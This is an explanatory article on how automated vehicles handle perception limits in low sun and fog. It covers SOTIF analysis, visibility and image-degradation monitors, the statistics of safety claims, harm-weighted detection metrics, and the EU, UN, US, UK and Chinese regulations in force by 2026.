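A camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of risk, while ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera. In SOTIF, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance, such as a camera's inability to record very bright and very dark areas at once. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour. Hawkins, in *Practical guidance*, gives the example of bright sunlight at an oblique angle and therefore advises manufacturers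 to include lighting in the ODD.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Low sun can fall into all four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The sun is behind the car, and tests show that the camera works | The sun is straight ahead and hides a pedestrian |
| Unknown | The sun flickers through a row of trees, which nobody has tested but the car can handle | A glass building reflects the sunset into the camera, which nobody has considered |

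The aim is to make both hazardous areas acceptably small. For low sun, the work might go like this:

1. The manufacturer specifies the function: the car detects pedestrians with a camera and brakes for them at up to 80 km/h.
2. It identifies the hazard, a missed pedestrian, and decides how much risk is acceptable.
3. It looks for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, including combinations such as low sun with a dirty windscreen or a wet road.
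4. It changes the system, for instance by adding a radar, lowering the speed in glare or excluding certain sun angles from the ODD.
5. It tests the known scenarios on a track and in traffic, at measured sun angles.
6. It searches for unknown scenarios through long drives and varied simulation, and discovers the glass building. The ODD limit doesn't cover this case, because the sun itself is behind the car, so the manufacturer returns to step 4.
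7. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps looking for new triggering conditions once the cars are in service.

Artificial images are a poor guide in step 3. Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021), in *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, added sun flare to KITTI images. The mAP of YOLOv3, an old detector, fell from 71 percent with weak flare to 29 percent with strong flare. In the tests by Dong, Kang and colleagues, simulated sunlight had no effect on a camera-based detector. Results this far apart probably reflect the two filters more than the effect of real sunlight, so a manufacturer would need to test real cameras facing the sun.

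Step 6 has no natural end because engineers cannot count the scenarios they have not thought of. They can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge roughly how likely the next disturbance is to be of a new kind. If they have recorded 200 disturbances and 10 of them are of a kind seen only once, that chance is about 10 in 200, or 5 percent. The estimate holds only for the roads and seasons covered by the data.

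### Noticing the limit in time

An ODD limit of 200 metres is useful only if the car can tell that visibility has fallen below it. One way is to compare similar objects at different distances. Suppose the brightness of a lane marking differs from that of the asphalt by 0.30 at 20 metres and by 0.15 at 60 metres. The fog equation gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.30/0.15)}{60-20} \approx 0.017 \text{ per metre}$$

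and a visibility of about 173 metres, so the car has left its ODD. This method assumes that the markings are equally worn and equally lit. It fails at night, when headlights light the near marking more strongly, and on snow-covered roads.

Another approach is to monitor the images themselves, as the small extra network by Becker and colleagues does. The researchers apply the same mixture of blur, noise or compression to two different photographs and train the network to produce similar outputs for both, and different outputs for other mixtures. The average output for clean images, $\mu$, serves as a reference. An image with output $z$ gets the score

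$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

and the car raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. On real bad weather, the monitor's separation score ranged from about 64 to 97, depending on the dataset and the weather. A score of 64 means that in only 64 of 100 random pairs does the bad-weather image look more degraded to the monitor than the clear one. Adding simulated weather to the training improved the results.

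The detector's confidence is a weaker warning of errors. When Khandal and Vidyarthi added noise and blur, YOLOv3's average confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.86, while its error rate almost doubled, from 14 to about 27 percent.

Becker and colleagues set $\tau$ by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean images. Even a low rate can be too high in a car. If the camera delivers ten images a second, one false alarm per 1,000 images means one every 100 seconds. The car could wait for 20 alarms in a row before reacting, but that takes two seconds, in which it travels 44 metres at 80 km/h.

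Fog is also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of foggy minutes and 5 percent of clear ones, and 1 percent of driving is in fog. Only about 15 percent of the flagged minutes would be foggy. Stopping the car at every alarm would annoy passengers and endanger traffic behind, but raising the alarm threshold would cause the monitor to miss more fog. NHTSA's questions about Tesla's degradation warnings concern this trade-off.

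The response to the alarm depends on whether a driver is available. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, lets the driver look away but requires them to take over on request. If they don't respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning an emergency stop, unless the danger is severe. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in that time. It must therefore detect a fog bank at that distance or be able to drive safely inside it for a while.

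A driverless car has to be able to stop by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of such vehicles, calls this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place. In fog, the safest place is rarely a traffic lane, because the drivers behind can't see far either. The regulation also requires tests to confirm that a car doesn't block lanes by stopping too often, as it might in patchy fog.

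### From a benchmark score to a safety claim

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 percent of foggy images. At ten images a second, five misses in a row leave the car without a detection for half a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of this in any given five images is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 0.03 percent. If they fully coincide, so that the detector misses the same pedestrian in every image, it is 20 percent, more than 600 times as high.

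The actual chance of five misses in a row lies between these values and can't be calculated from the average miss rate alone. Suppose the detector never finds 10 percent of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear grey in fog, and misses the others in 11 percent of images. The average miss rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of five misses in a row is 10 percent, almost entirely because of the pedestrians it never finds. Fog, glare and dirt all last longer than half a second, so their effects are likely to persist from one image to the next. A manufacturer therefore has to use video to measure how long the detector goes without finding a pedestrian.

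A manufacturer can in principle test the whole system directly by driving it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet has fewer than one failure per million kilometres in fog, the fleet has to drive about three million kilometres in fog without a failure, since at a rate of one per million the chance of seeing none over that distance is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. If fog makes up 1 percent of the fleet's driving, that takes 300 million kilometres. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million kilometres in fog. Strictly, an update to the detector restarts the count, unless the manufacturer can show that the new version is no worse.

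Targets for fatal crashes are even harder to verify. The European Commission suggests an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need more than eight years.

An overall risk target can hide a serious problem in fog. If the risk in fog is 20 times as high as in clear weather and fog makes up 1 percent of driving, the overall risk rises by only 19 percent. The EU regulation partly guards against this by requiring two comparisons with human drivers, one for the system as a whole and one for each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario comparison is more useful for weather, but the manufacturer will seldom have enough fog data for it and has to rely mainly on simulation and track tests. The simulation has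 to match physical tests, and the regulation doesn't accept it as a replacement for them.

### Weighting errors by harm

Average precision (AP) gives the same weight to a pedestrian on a distant pavement as to one in front of the car. Suppose a test includes 100 pedestrians. Detector A misses ten on the pavement, while detector B misses five on the pavement and two in the car's path. B has the higher recall, at 93 percent compared with 90 percent for A. But if a miss in the car's path counts as 1 and a miss on the pavement as 0.01, B's weighted loss is 2.05 and A's is 0.10.

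Researchers have proposed several ways to choose such weights. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, base them on an object's distance from the car, its heading and its relative speed. They compared nine detectors on nuScenes and found that those at the top of the usual ranking were often not the safest choice.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid setting weights by hand. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how much the planned path changes:

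$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the planner's probability for the vehicle's position $x$ at a future time, $o^{*}$ the true objects, $o$ the detected ones and $D_{\text{KL}}$ a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Missing a pedestrian ahead changes the planner's probabilities far more than missing a parked car behind the vehicle. Where this metric and the standard ones differed, people's judgments matched this metric 79 percent of the time.

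The metric's score depends on the planner, though. If the planner doesn't respond to cyclists, missing one doesn't affect the score. The metric also measures how much the plan changes rather than the resulting harm, so braking for a false object may count as much as failing to brake for a real one. It is a useful addition to mAP in bad weather, but it can't replace tests of the whole car.

### What the rules require

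The rules in force or adopted by late 2026 mostly let the manufacturer choose its weather limits and then hold it to them.

The UN regulation on driver assistance accepts that a system may not recognize certain environmental conditions, because the driver remains in control. For automated lane keeping, however, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The French transport ministry (DGITM, 2022) quotes a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) for such systems that explicitly includes weather.

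The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires the vehicle to recognize rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity as conditions of its operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle must also anticipate when it is about to leave its ODD and stop when it reaches the boundary. The regulation's definition of operational safety closely resembles safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and includes missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight. Auditors must be competent in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. Tests must cover different environmental conditions within the ODD. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the vehicle remains safe.

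But the regulation sets no minimum visibility and doesn't define the "adequate robustness" it requires of perception in bad weather. One of its stricter requirements is that the car must avoid hitting a road user who cuts in 1.41 seconds before a collision at a relative speed of 50 km/h, whatever the environmental conditions. That figure is based on braking at 6 m/s². On packed snow, where a car may manage only 2 m/s², it would need about 3.7 seconds. A manufacturer would have to slow the car down, exclude snow from the ODD or justify different values.

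*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these weather requirements unchanged. It prepares for the first exemption from the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type and year, which would apply to valet parking systems that drive at no more than 30 km/h. It also lets these systems continue if they only appeared to leave the operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a brief positioning error.

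On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel versions, UN Regulation 185 for countries that approve vehicle types in advance and Global Technical Regulation 26 for a separate but overlapping group that includes the United States and China. The draft of the global regulation, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a safety case, combine simulation with track and road tests, and monitor their vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in May 2026 the UN working party responsible for the rules sought a three-year extension for its drafting group to work on further items after June.

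The global regulation has no direct force in the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement it through its own rulemaking. Apart from the darkness tests for automatic braking in FMVSS 127, US federal standards set few requirements for how well a car must perceive in bad conditions, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls. California goes further and, before it permits driverless services, requires the manufacturer to name common conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, in which its cars can't drive reliably, and to describe how the cars react to them.

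Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is assessed on whether it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances in which it is intended to travel, which can include weather. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so much of the detail was still missing in late 2026.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the driver fails to take over when prompted, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. China's representative at the UN said in January that the national rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.
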